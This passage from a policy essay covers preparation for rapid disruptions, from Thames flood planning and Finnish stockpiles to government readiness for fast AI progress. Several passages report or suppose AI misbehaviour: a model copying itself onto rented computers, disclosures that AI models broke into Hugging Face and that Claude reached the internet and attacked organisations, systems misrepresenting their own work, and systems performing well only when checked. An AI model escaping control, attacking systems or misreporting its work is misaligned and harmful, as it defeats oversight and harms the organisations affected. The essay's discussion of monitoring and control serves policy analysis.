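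London has used this approach since 2012. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) calls its plan the first in the UK to recommend how to manage tidal flooding for a range of possible climates. The planners considered many options and rejected those that would fail, cost too much, harm the environment or obstruct shipping, which left four pathways, according to the London Climate Change Partnership (2021). Every five years the agency checks how the estuary is changing, and every ten years it updates the plan, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The plan benefits 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion.

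By the plan's first full review, sea level rise had accelerated and defences were wearing out faster. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency still expected to have to replace or upgrade the barrier by 2070, but it moved the deadline for choosing an option from 2050 to 2040 because planning and approval would take longer than it had assumed. It had originally favoured two options, but the costs and benefits of the alternatives had since become much closer. It therefore kept all of them open, which would have been harder if the government had committed to one design in 2012.

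In August 2026, officials told the Financial Times that the Thames Barrier will need replacing between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion (IET, *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*). Greenwich Wire (2026) reports that the gates have been closing more often than the Environment Agency expected. The current plan allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, so a replacement in the 2050s would have to be chosen between 2020 and 2030. The agency's deadline for choosing is still 2040, which would leave only 10 to 20 years.

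The signal has therefore worked, but it does not determine who should pay. No one has yet arranged funding for the £20 billion, according to Insurance Business' *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*. The Environment Agency owns only 12 percent of the estuary's flood defences, so many other landowners also have to act.

Flooding on the Thames is easier to prepare for than most rapid disruptions. Engineers know what a flood does and how to stop one, and the sea rises by only millimetres a year, so a review every five years is frequent enough. A panel that reviewed AI on the same schedule and met in December 2021 would next meet in December 2026, four years after ChatGPT was released.

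### Rating what a government can do

Mengesha and colleagues apply similar reasoning to crises caused by AI, arguing that officials can work out what a crisis would require of them without knowing how likely it is. If an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, somebody would have to detect it, and an agency with the legal power to have the computers shut down would have to take charge.

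One way to prepare is to plan for scenarios chosen for variety instead of likelihood. One such set has four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, the scenarios vary in three features with two possible values each, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and the aim is to cover all eight combinations. This variety is meant to avoid a fault in earlier American planning, in which 12 of the 15 national scenarios concerned terrorism.

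The researchers then rate government capabilities, such as cutting off an AI system already in use, against each scenario. For each capability, raters ask whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score how well it would work and how much harm it would do, each from 1 to 3.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly without doing severe harm. A stricter rule counts only those in which the capability changes the course of the crisis. A worst-case rule counts only threats to humanity's survival against which the capability helps and has no substitute.

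In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But mobilising institutions changed the course of the crisis in only 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems in use did so in 32 percent, without severe harm. Governments may therefore need good coordination in almost every crisis and still lack the one power that would end a particular crisis. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was larger for loss of control (62 percent) than for cyberattacks (36 percent).

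The pilot was too small for anyone to rely on these figures. The raters were the team's own members, and they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, and only seven of them threatened humanity's survival. With 28 scenarios, a complete set of ratings would cover 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, each needing up to five judgements from every rater.

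In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response. This is one of the more alarming results, but it may also be partly due to how the researchers define "indispensable". They include capabilities that other essential measures depend on, which raises the total.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out probabilities does not make the method neutral. If half the scenarios were cyberattacks, for example, computer security would look broadly useful.

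### How the decision rule changes the choice

The choice of rule can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country can afford only one of three measures, and the table gives the number of lives each would save.

| | Pandemic | Long power failure | Volcanic winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths without preparation | 500,000 | 50,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Lives saved by trained emergency coordinators | 100,000 | 15,000 | 500,000 |
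| Lives saved by a medical stockpile | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives saved by emergency food production | 0 | 0 | 4,000,000 |

A minister who prepares for the most likely event might expect a pandemic and buy the medical stockpile. One who wants help that is useful almost everywhere would choose the coordinators, who prevent at least 5 percent of deaths in every scenario. One who prepares for the worst case would choose emergency food, because it cuts deaths in the volcanic winter from 10 million to 6 million.

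Regret depends on how the country measures success. If the country counts lives, the largest regret is 3.5 million for the coordinators and 200,000 for emergency food, so food is the better choice. If it counts the percentage of deaths prevented, the largest regret is 35 percentage points for the coordinators and 40 for food, so the coordinators are the better choice.

Probabilities still matter, but officials may not need to agree on exact figures. Suppose the pandemic and the power failure each have probability *q*, and the volcanic winter has probability *p*. Emergency food saves more lives on average than the coordinators if

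4,000,000*p* > 500,000*p* + 115,000*q*

Choosing food saves more lives on average whenever the probability of the winter, *p*, is more than about one-thirtieth of the probability of a pandemic, *q*. Someone who thinks the winter is a tenth as likely as a pandemic and someone who thinks it is half as likely should both choose food if they want to save the most lives on average. They would need to settle their disagreement only if one of their estimates were below about a thirtieth.

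### Finland's stocks and training

Finland keeps more general capacity ready than most rich countries. In 2018 its government set targets of six months' supply of grain and five months' supply of imported fuel. Companies must hold three to ten months' supply of many essential medicines. Shelters have room for about 4.8 million of the country's 5.6 million people. Since 1961, Finland has also run national defence courses lasting three to four weeks, in which politicians, executives, journalists and officials learn together how the country would function in a crisis.

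The government's stocks cost little. Fuel and electricity users pay for them through a levy, which for years was about two-thirds of a cent on a litre of petrol. The levy raised a little over €40 million a year, or about €8 per person. These figures exclude what companies spend on their own compulsory stocks and what builders spend on the shelters they must include in large buildings.

In March 2020, Finland opened its reserve of medical supplies while other countries were competing for masks. The reserve solved the problem only briefly. Within weeks, the agency that ran it had bought masks from China that were unfit for hospital use, and the agency's chief executive lost his job. Finland's trusted institutions and public services may also have helped it through the pandemic, so nobody can say how much the stocks contributed.

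Finland built this system with a particular danger in mind. It fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944 and shares a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia. Sweden, which stayed out of the Second World War, ran down most of its emergency stocks after the Cold War and has since had to rebuild them. Finland is therefore good evidence that the memory of a threat can lead a country to maintain general capacity for decades, but weaker evidence that a country would keep paying to prepare for something it had never experienced.

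Elsewhere, capacity has often declined once concern faded. In 2006, California began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and about 50 million masks to prepare for an influenza pandemic. In 2011, during a budget crisis, the state stopped paying to maintain them, which saved at most $5.8 million a year, or less than 3 percent of what it had spent. Plans also become outdated. Mengesha and colleagues note that a set of American scenarios from the mid-2000s still shaped the national list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed.

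Governments can slow the decay of emergency stocks by funding them through a separate levy, as Finland does, and by selling old grain and medicines on the ordinary market before they spoil. Skills also need renewing because staff move on. If 15 percent of officials change jobs each year, only about 61 percent of those who took part in an exercise will still be in their posts three years later.

### Emergency laws that expire

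Drafting an emergency law in advance requires little more than the time of lawyers and legislators. The main danger is that a government will use the law for its own purposes or keep it in force after the emergency. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date. Parliament withdrew those powers in June, but the government kept using other states of emergency for years.

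An expiry date does little if the person who holds the powers can also renew them. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. Under the stricter rule in South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60 percent of members.

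Governments may avoid using an emergency law with strong safeguards if one with weaker safeguards will do. During the Covid-19 pandemic, South Africa declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it month by month without a parliamentary vote, and it stayed in force for more than two years. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers did not use the act in 2020, and relied mainly on an older public health law and the new Coronavirus Act. Legislators who write a standby law therefore need to check which other powers ministers could use to get around it.

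Evidence that such powers save lives is weak. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt reported in 2022 that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They suspected that governments were using disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries with powerful executives may also have worse government in other ways, so the finding does not prove that the powers caused the extra deaths. But it suggests that a standby law should grant narrow powers for specific tasks, such as approving a medical test quickly or requiring a company to report an accident, instead of general permission to rule by decree.

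### Exercises that require action

Exercises are fairly cheap, and they often reveal weaknesses. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana spent five days working through an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans. The exercise cost less than $1 million. The officials foresaw that many thousands of people would be unable to leave, but they had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina struck 13 months later, partly because the federal government had not provided enough money for follow-up work.

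Some regulators can force organizations to correct the faults an exercise reveals. American nuclear power plants must hold a large emergency exercise with local and state authorities every two years. If the regulator finds emergency preparations inadequate and nobody corrects them within four months, it can shut down the reactor. In 2009, American regulators tested how the 19 largest banking groups would cope with a deeper recession. Ten needed a total of $74.6 billion in extra capital and had six months to raise it or take it from the government.

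Each of these tests had a clear standard and an outsider who could punish failure. A government that tests itself usually has neither. It could partly make up for this by having independent reviewers publish the findings and setting a date by which ministers must either fund each correction or explain to the legislature why they have not.

Reviewing officials' performance in exercises would give them a reason to choose easy scenarios, so the reviewers should write the scenarios. Setting a standard is harder for an unfamiliar disruption, because nobody knows what a good response would look like. Researchers often measure the benefit of exercises by asking participants whether they feel better prepared, which is poor evidence that they are.

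### Food without sunlight

A large volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, so the number could be much lower.

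Storing a year's food for everyone would be extremely expensive. A person who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day needs about 219 kilograms of grain a year, at 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram. For 8.2 billion people, that is about 1.8 billion tonnes, well over half of the world's annual grain harvest. At $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $450 billion, excluding storage, and buying it quickly would raise food prices for the poor.

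The engineer David Denkenberger and his colleagues at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a small research charity, study foods that people could produce with little or no sunlight. Mushrooms can grow on dead wood, factories can turn plant fibre into sugar, and some bacteria make protein from natural gas. Seaweed needs some light but grows quickly in dim conditions. Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, after a nuclear war, seaweed farms in the tropics could expand within 9 to 14 months to supply the equivalent of about 45 percent of the world's food demand, including seaweed used for animal feed and fuel. People could get only about 15 percent of their diet from seaweed, mainly because it contains so much iodine.

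The charity's work costs a few million dollars a year, which is tiny compared with the possible benefit. The main weakness is that nobody has expanded production of any of these foods nearly as fast as necessary. The estimates also depend on countries keeping their factories running and trading with each other after the worst disaster in history. A government could cheaply reduce the uncertainty about speed by paying a paper mill to convert some of its equipment to make sugar and measuring how long it took.

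### Island refuges

If a disaster cannot be stopped, some people might survive it on a remote island. The best evidence comes from pandemics. In 1918, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of influenza. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where officials let an infected ship land, about a fifth of the population died. New Zealand's record against Covid-19 is a more recent example.

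Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, New Zealand researchers who study catastrophic risks, concluded in 2023 that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu would be among the best places to survive a loss of sunlight. Because people already live on these islands, preparing them would cost far less than building a refuge from nothing. But the islands depend on imports. New Zealand exports a great deal of food, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its petrol and diesel. Without fuel, spare parts and medicines, it might struggle to harvest and distribute the food it grows.

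A purpose-built refuge might add little. The researcher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that many people already live in isolated places, work on submarines or have access to bunkers, so an extra refuge would help only in a disaster that killed all of these people but spared the refuge's occupants.

Refuges also do nothing for the billions of people outside them. They are meant to prevent human extinction and would be of little use in a disruption that changed how everyone lived without killing them. An island would give little protection from a hostile AI system that could reach it over the internet or send machines there.

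### Whether stocks help when change does not stop

Even a large stockpile eventually runs out. *A Framework for a Comprehensive National Future Readiness Index* (Jawad and Sala-i-Martin, 2025) distinguishes temporary shocks, where resilience helps an economy return to its old path, from permanent ones, which require it to adapt. Its example of a permanent shock is the car, which eliminated most of the work of blacksmiths, harness makers and carriage drivers. A government that had tried in 1905 to protect those trades until business recovered would have wasted its money.

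This is a good objection to relying on stocks alone, but a stock can give people time to adapt. Suppose a country has enough fuel for *S* months of normal use. If people cut their use by a fraction *c*, and imports still provide a fraction *m* of the normal supply, the stock lasts

*T* = *S* / (1 − *c* − *m*)

If imports stop and people use as much as usual, the country's reserve lasts five months. If people use 30 percent less and half the normal imports still arrive, it lasts 25 months, which might be long enough to find other suppliers or replace some equipment.

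Advice to adapt also assumes that people can tell what to adapt to. That a blacksmith in 1905 should have learned to repair cars is more obvious now than it was then. The car economy also lasted for generations. If change keeps accelerating, a worker might spend two years learning a new trade and find that it too has disappeared.

If change is continuing, support that is not tied to a particular job or product would be more useful. A government could prepare a way to pay people who lose their work, as many governments had to do in 2020, without knowing which jobs would go first. Adaptive pathways also suit continuing change better than stockpiles do, as long as officials review them often enough and can introduce the next measure before the current one fails.

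## Preparing for rapid change driven by AI

Stocks give people time to adapt, but if change continues, people have to keep adapting after the stocks run out. AI is the main candidate cause of such change, and three groups have published programmes for dealing with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is mostly about who will hold power and how well they will use it. Chan and colleagues fear that AI research could accelerate inside a few companies before anyone outside notices. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable AI to spread widely and worry that institutions will adapt badly.

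### Three programmes for different problems

MacAskill and Moorhouse want to stop a small group from gaining irreversible control. Governments could keep data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and ensure many organisations can use the best AI. Developers could also decide in advance when an AI system should refuse an order. For example, a president might order a system to do something that may violate the constitution, and its developers need to have decided how sure it must be of the violation before it refuses. Chan and colleagues explain that this matters because someone seizing power will need fewer people to cooperate if AI takes over key state functions.

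MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to start designing institutions to address questions that few governments have considered, such as who may claim resources in space and what rights a conscious AI system should have. Early rules can be wrong and still last for decades, but conditional rules reduce that risk. For example, a limit on claims in space might take effect only once the space economy reached 1 percent of Earth's. Machine-learning researchers could help by refusing as a group to work for companies that violate agreed limits, but they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

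Chan and colleagues focus on AI companies. Developers use their newest systems internally first, so an intelligence explosion could begin with systems no outsider has seen. Existing reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or do not specify which figures to report. California's law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but not to report how much of their research AI carries out.

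Chan and colleagues want companies to report that share, the pace of improvement, any incidents, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. OpenAI has released one figure of this kind. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September 2026 at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding stock. Independent inspectors could also work inside AI companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

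The same programme would give governments ways to restrain automated research. They could require safety measures before a company expands it, make companies test some systems on computers with no internet connection, or prepare to pause particular work in a data centre. Governments would also write emergency plans and pay for defences such as new medicines against engineered diseases.

Kapoor and colleagues focus on what happens after AI is deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute objected to treating AI as a separate species, and Kapoor and colleagues' programme deals with hospitals, courts and employers as much as with AI models. They want researchers to find out what limits AI's benefits or exposes people to harm, and they want the institutions responsible to be reformed. They criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving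 cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. So far, they have mostly set out research questions rather than measures that a minister could adopt.

Most of the experts who answered a 2026 survey wanted a coordinated "resilience infrastructure" led by institutions, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* calls for large, coordinated investment in the human and institutional side of AI. These calls show that coordinated action is popular among specialists, but they are not evidence that any particular reform would work.

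### Measures that all three programmes support

All three groups want better evidence about how much AI research is done by AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without an agreed trigger, each advance may look too small to justify a response.

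The wording of such a trigger would matter a lot. By the summer of 2026, for example, AI was writing most of Anthropic's approved code but doing only about a quarter of its research and development without close supervision. A trigger set at half would have been met by the first measure but not the second. A company that disliked the consequences could choose whichever measure suited it, so governments would have to define the trigger before anyone knew whom it would affect.

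Company records and outside tests would work best together, because outsiders cannot easily check a company's account of its own research, and a test may use tasks that are unlike real research. The open-ended research tests that Kapoor and colleagues are running could show whether a rising share of automated work means that AI can do new science or only that it can write more code.

The programmes also agree on defences that work whoever causes the harm. A hospital with secure computers and a supply of broad-spectrum antiviral drugs is better protected against criminals, hostile states and AI systems that escape control. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend that governments pay technical experts more and hire skilled people who lack formal qualifications, which would help in any of these cases. Someone who shares Cowen's agnosticism could support all of this, because none of it depends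 on a forecast of when AI will transform society.

Researchers agree less about who should have the most capable AI systems. Wide access prevents a few people from monopolising AI, but it also helps anyone who wants to misuse it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want broad access but would withhold dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon. They point out that merging all advanced AI development into one project could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but would concentrate power. Kapoor and colleagues prioritise defences because they expect capable models to spread anyway.

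### Slowing AI to gain time

Slower AI development would give every other measure more time to work. If the doubling time of AI time horizons rose from 3.6 months to 7.2, the horizons would grow 32-fold during a three-year legislative process instead of about 1,000-fold. Safety researchers could use the time to look for better ways to check what AI systems are doing, and governments could train staff, pass laws and build vaccine factories. If researchers and governments did none of this, they would face much the same problem later.

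MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country and its allies could build a large lead and then use some of it to proceed more carefully. But they could slow down only for as long as rivals needed to catch up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. A developer that paused for longer than that could lose its lead even over open models. Trying to build a longer lead could also be dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might threaten or attack a rival that seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

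Governments could adopt rules that are worth having whether or not AI causes rapid change, such as compulsory safety tests before release. But a company that cannot sell a new model may still use it to build the next one, so rules on release might do little to slow research. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. Such a limit would require reliable measurements of those capabilities, which are hard to make for the longest tasks.

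A stranger proposal from MacAskill and Moorhouse is to speed up AI research now so that the fastest phase of progress is less extreme. Suppose AI software can double in efficiency ten times before a shortage of computing power stops it. If human researchers find five of those doublings at their ordinary pace, AI will have only five left to find quickly. People would also have longer to benefit from AI advice before making the hardest decisions.

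This plan gives up calm years that governments could have used to prepare. If software could double twenty times, the fast phase would arrive sooner and still be very large. The argument for the plan would also suit companies that want to go faster for commercial reasons. The plan needs no agreement between rivals, but it seems much riskier than slowing research once research has become fast.

### Whether rivals could agree to slow down

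Cowen thinks international cooperation to restrain AI is unachievable, and the incentives partly support this view. Each company or country would like the others to slow down while it continues. Even one that wanted to stop might carry on because it could not tell whether its rivals had stopped.

Rivals have sometimes overcome this problem. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors visit their bases. But inspectors could count missiles, both sides had many other nuclear weapons, and the treaty was signed about four decades after the nuclear arms race began.

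Large data centres are also hard to hide, which makes AI easier to monitor than most software. Inspectors would still have to find out what the computers were doing, because a company could disguise automated AI research as work for customers. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of checking compliance before they need them. Rivals don't have to trust each other yet to do this, and it would make a later agreement more realistic.

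MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leader could address the problem of incentives by promising to share power and wealth with those who fall behind. As with the deal between the United States and China described earlier, a guaranteed share may be worth more than a gamble on winning everything. The followers would have to believe that the leader would keep its promise after it no longer needed them. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this very challenging and hope that AI could help, but that help might not come until the race was nearly over.

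Cowen's objection is strong against a long worldwide halt but weaker against a short pause at a few companies, because a government can impose that pause in its own territory without a treaty. The pause would last only while that government considered the delay acceptable. If capable models spread, people will need the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend whether or not a pause succeeds.

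### Using AI to speed up government decisions

AI could also help governments respond faster. In the hypothetical outbreak described earlier, if AI tools halved the time needed to detect the outbreak and obtain legal authority, the total delay would fall from 14 days to 11.5, and infections would grow about tenfold instead of sixteenfold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start using AI tools that check claims during a debate, forecast the effects of policies and teach politicians about unfamiliar subjects. When they wrote in 2025, British and American officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Departments could revise their purchasing rules, sign confidentiality agreements with AI companies and train staff before an emergency. These steps would be useful even if AI progress slowed. However, leaders might still ignore good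 advice. Politicians already choose advisers partly for their loyalty, and they might prefer an AI system that agreed with them.

Officials also need good reasons to trust the systems' output. Chan and colleagues report that today's AI systems sometimes misrepresent their own work, and that nobody has worked out how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI. In late November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute's leaders also wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend, Faisal reports.

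MacAskill and Moorhouse think an AI system could earn trust by making forecasts and answering questions that people can later check. This should work fairly well for routine matters such as predicting hospital admissions. It is less convincing for rare decisions, such as how to respond to an apparent attack, because the system's record would include few similar cases. A system with unintended aims might also give good answers only when people could check them.

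Consulting several advisers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five advisers each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If all five copy their answers from the same AI model, the majority will be wrong 10 percent of the time, and their agreement will make the answer look more reliable than it is.

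Governments should begin by using AI for work that people can check much faster than they can do it. An official can quickly confirm that a law cited in a draft exists, but not that closing a border will do more good than harm. Departments also need some staff who can still work without AI, because an emergency might involve the AI systems themselves failing.

### What governments had in place by December 2026

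The European Commission has some of the clearest legal powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 percent of their yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Incidents from that summer are the first major test of these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

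The Commission asked both companies for more information in October. In early December it was still assessing their replies, and Bloomberg reported that formal investigations might open that month or in January. If they do, they will open about five months after OpenAI's disclosure. AI time horizons grow about 2.6-fold in that time if they double every 3.6 months. A later case might move faster, because the Commission gained its powers only after OpenAI's disclosure and needed to establish the facts.

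The law may also cover less than regulators need. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the law exempts research and that lawyers dispute how far it applies to the two companies. Stanciuc notes that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers' doubts prove correct, the Commission will have much less power over the internal work that most worries Chan and colleagues.

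The United States has acted faster but with less clarity. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. This secrecy makes it hard for companies to prepare for the rules and prevents outsiders from judging whether officials apply them fairly.

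On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to conclude during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims: people should be able to understand and correct what AI does, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it. None of these explicitly limits the pace of development, so even a successful compact would not show that Cowen is wrong about restraint. Britain is putting the agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

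Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, and the government has budgeted another £500 million for testing frontier AI and improving defences against cyberattacks. A separate bill, which Parliament had not yet passed, would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government had promised only to review whether the bill should also cover government services. A few days earlier, attackers who may have used AI tools had hit the Department for Work and Pensions.

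| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Part of the response delay it could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers to investigate and fine developers | In force since 2 August | Legal authority, with doubts about internal research |
| US export controls on AI models | In force, and used in June | Legal authority |
| US access to models before release | Voluntary, with details unpublished | Detection, by up to 30 days before release |
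| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | In operation, but voluntary | Detection |
| UK 24-hour reporting of cyberattacks | Bill not yet passed | Detection |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | Agreement, if countries adopt it |

The American export controls have reduced delay the most so far, because officials already had the authority and used it within weeks of deciding to act on AI. They also show the danger of standby powers without published criteria, because it is harder to detect whether a government is favouring one company when the criteria are secret.

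Governments had also done some practice. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about them. Both dealt with cybersecurity, which is only one of the dangers. Chan and colleagues recommend plans for severe job losses, conflict between states and loss of control over AI. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that AI companies were preparing for the aftermath of a major incident. Such plans may protect a company's staff and reputation, but a company cannot decide who will pay unemployed workers or keep hospitals open.

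*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which dozens of current and former US officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department, so their views may not be typical of government. Still, the officials' concern could make it easier to win support for planning.

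### Gaps that the authors acknowledge

MacAskill and Moorhouse call their list of preparations partial. They do not know which rights AI systems should have, and they warn that some rights could make it easier for AI to take over. They therefore favour measures that improve decisions in general, which would help with problems missing from the list.

Kapoor and colleagues find that few people study both AI's potential and the obstacles to using it. They have not yet answered their own questions about how to speed up drug testing.

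The question about computing power is unsettled, and Chan and colleagues also lack good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. They leave open which companies should face the strictest reporting rules. A low threshold would burden small developers, while a high one might miss a company about to catch up with the leaders. AI companies already hold much of the missing data, so a reporting law could fill part of this gap within months, even if people still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is.
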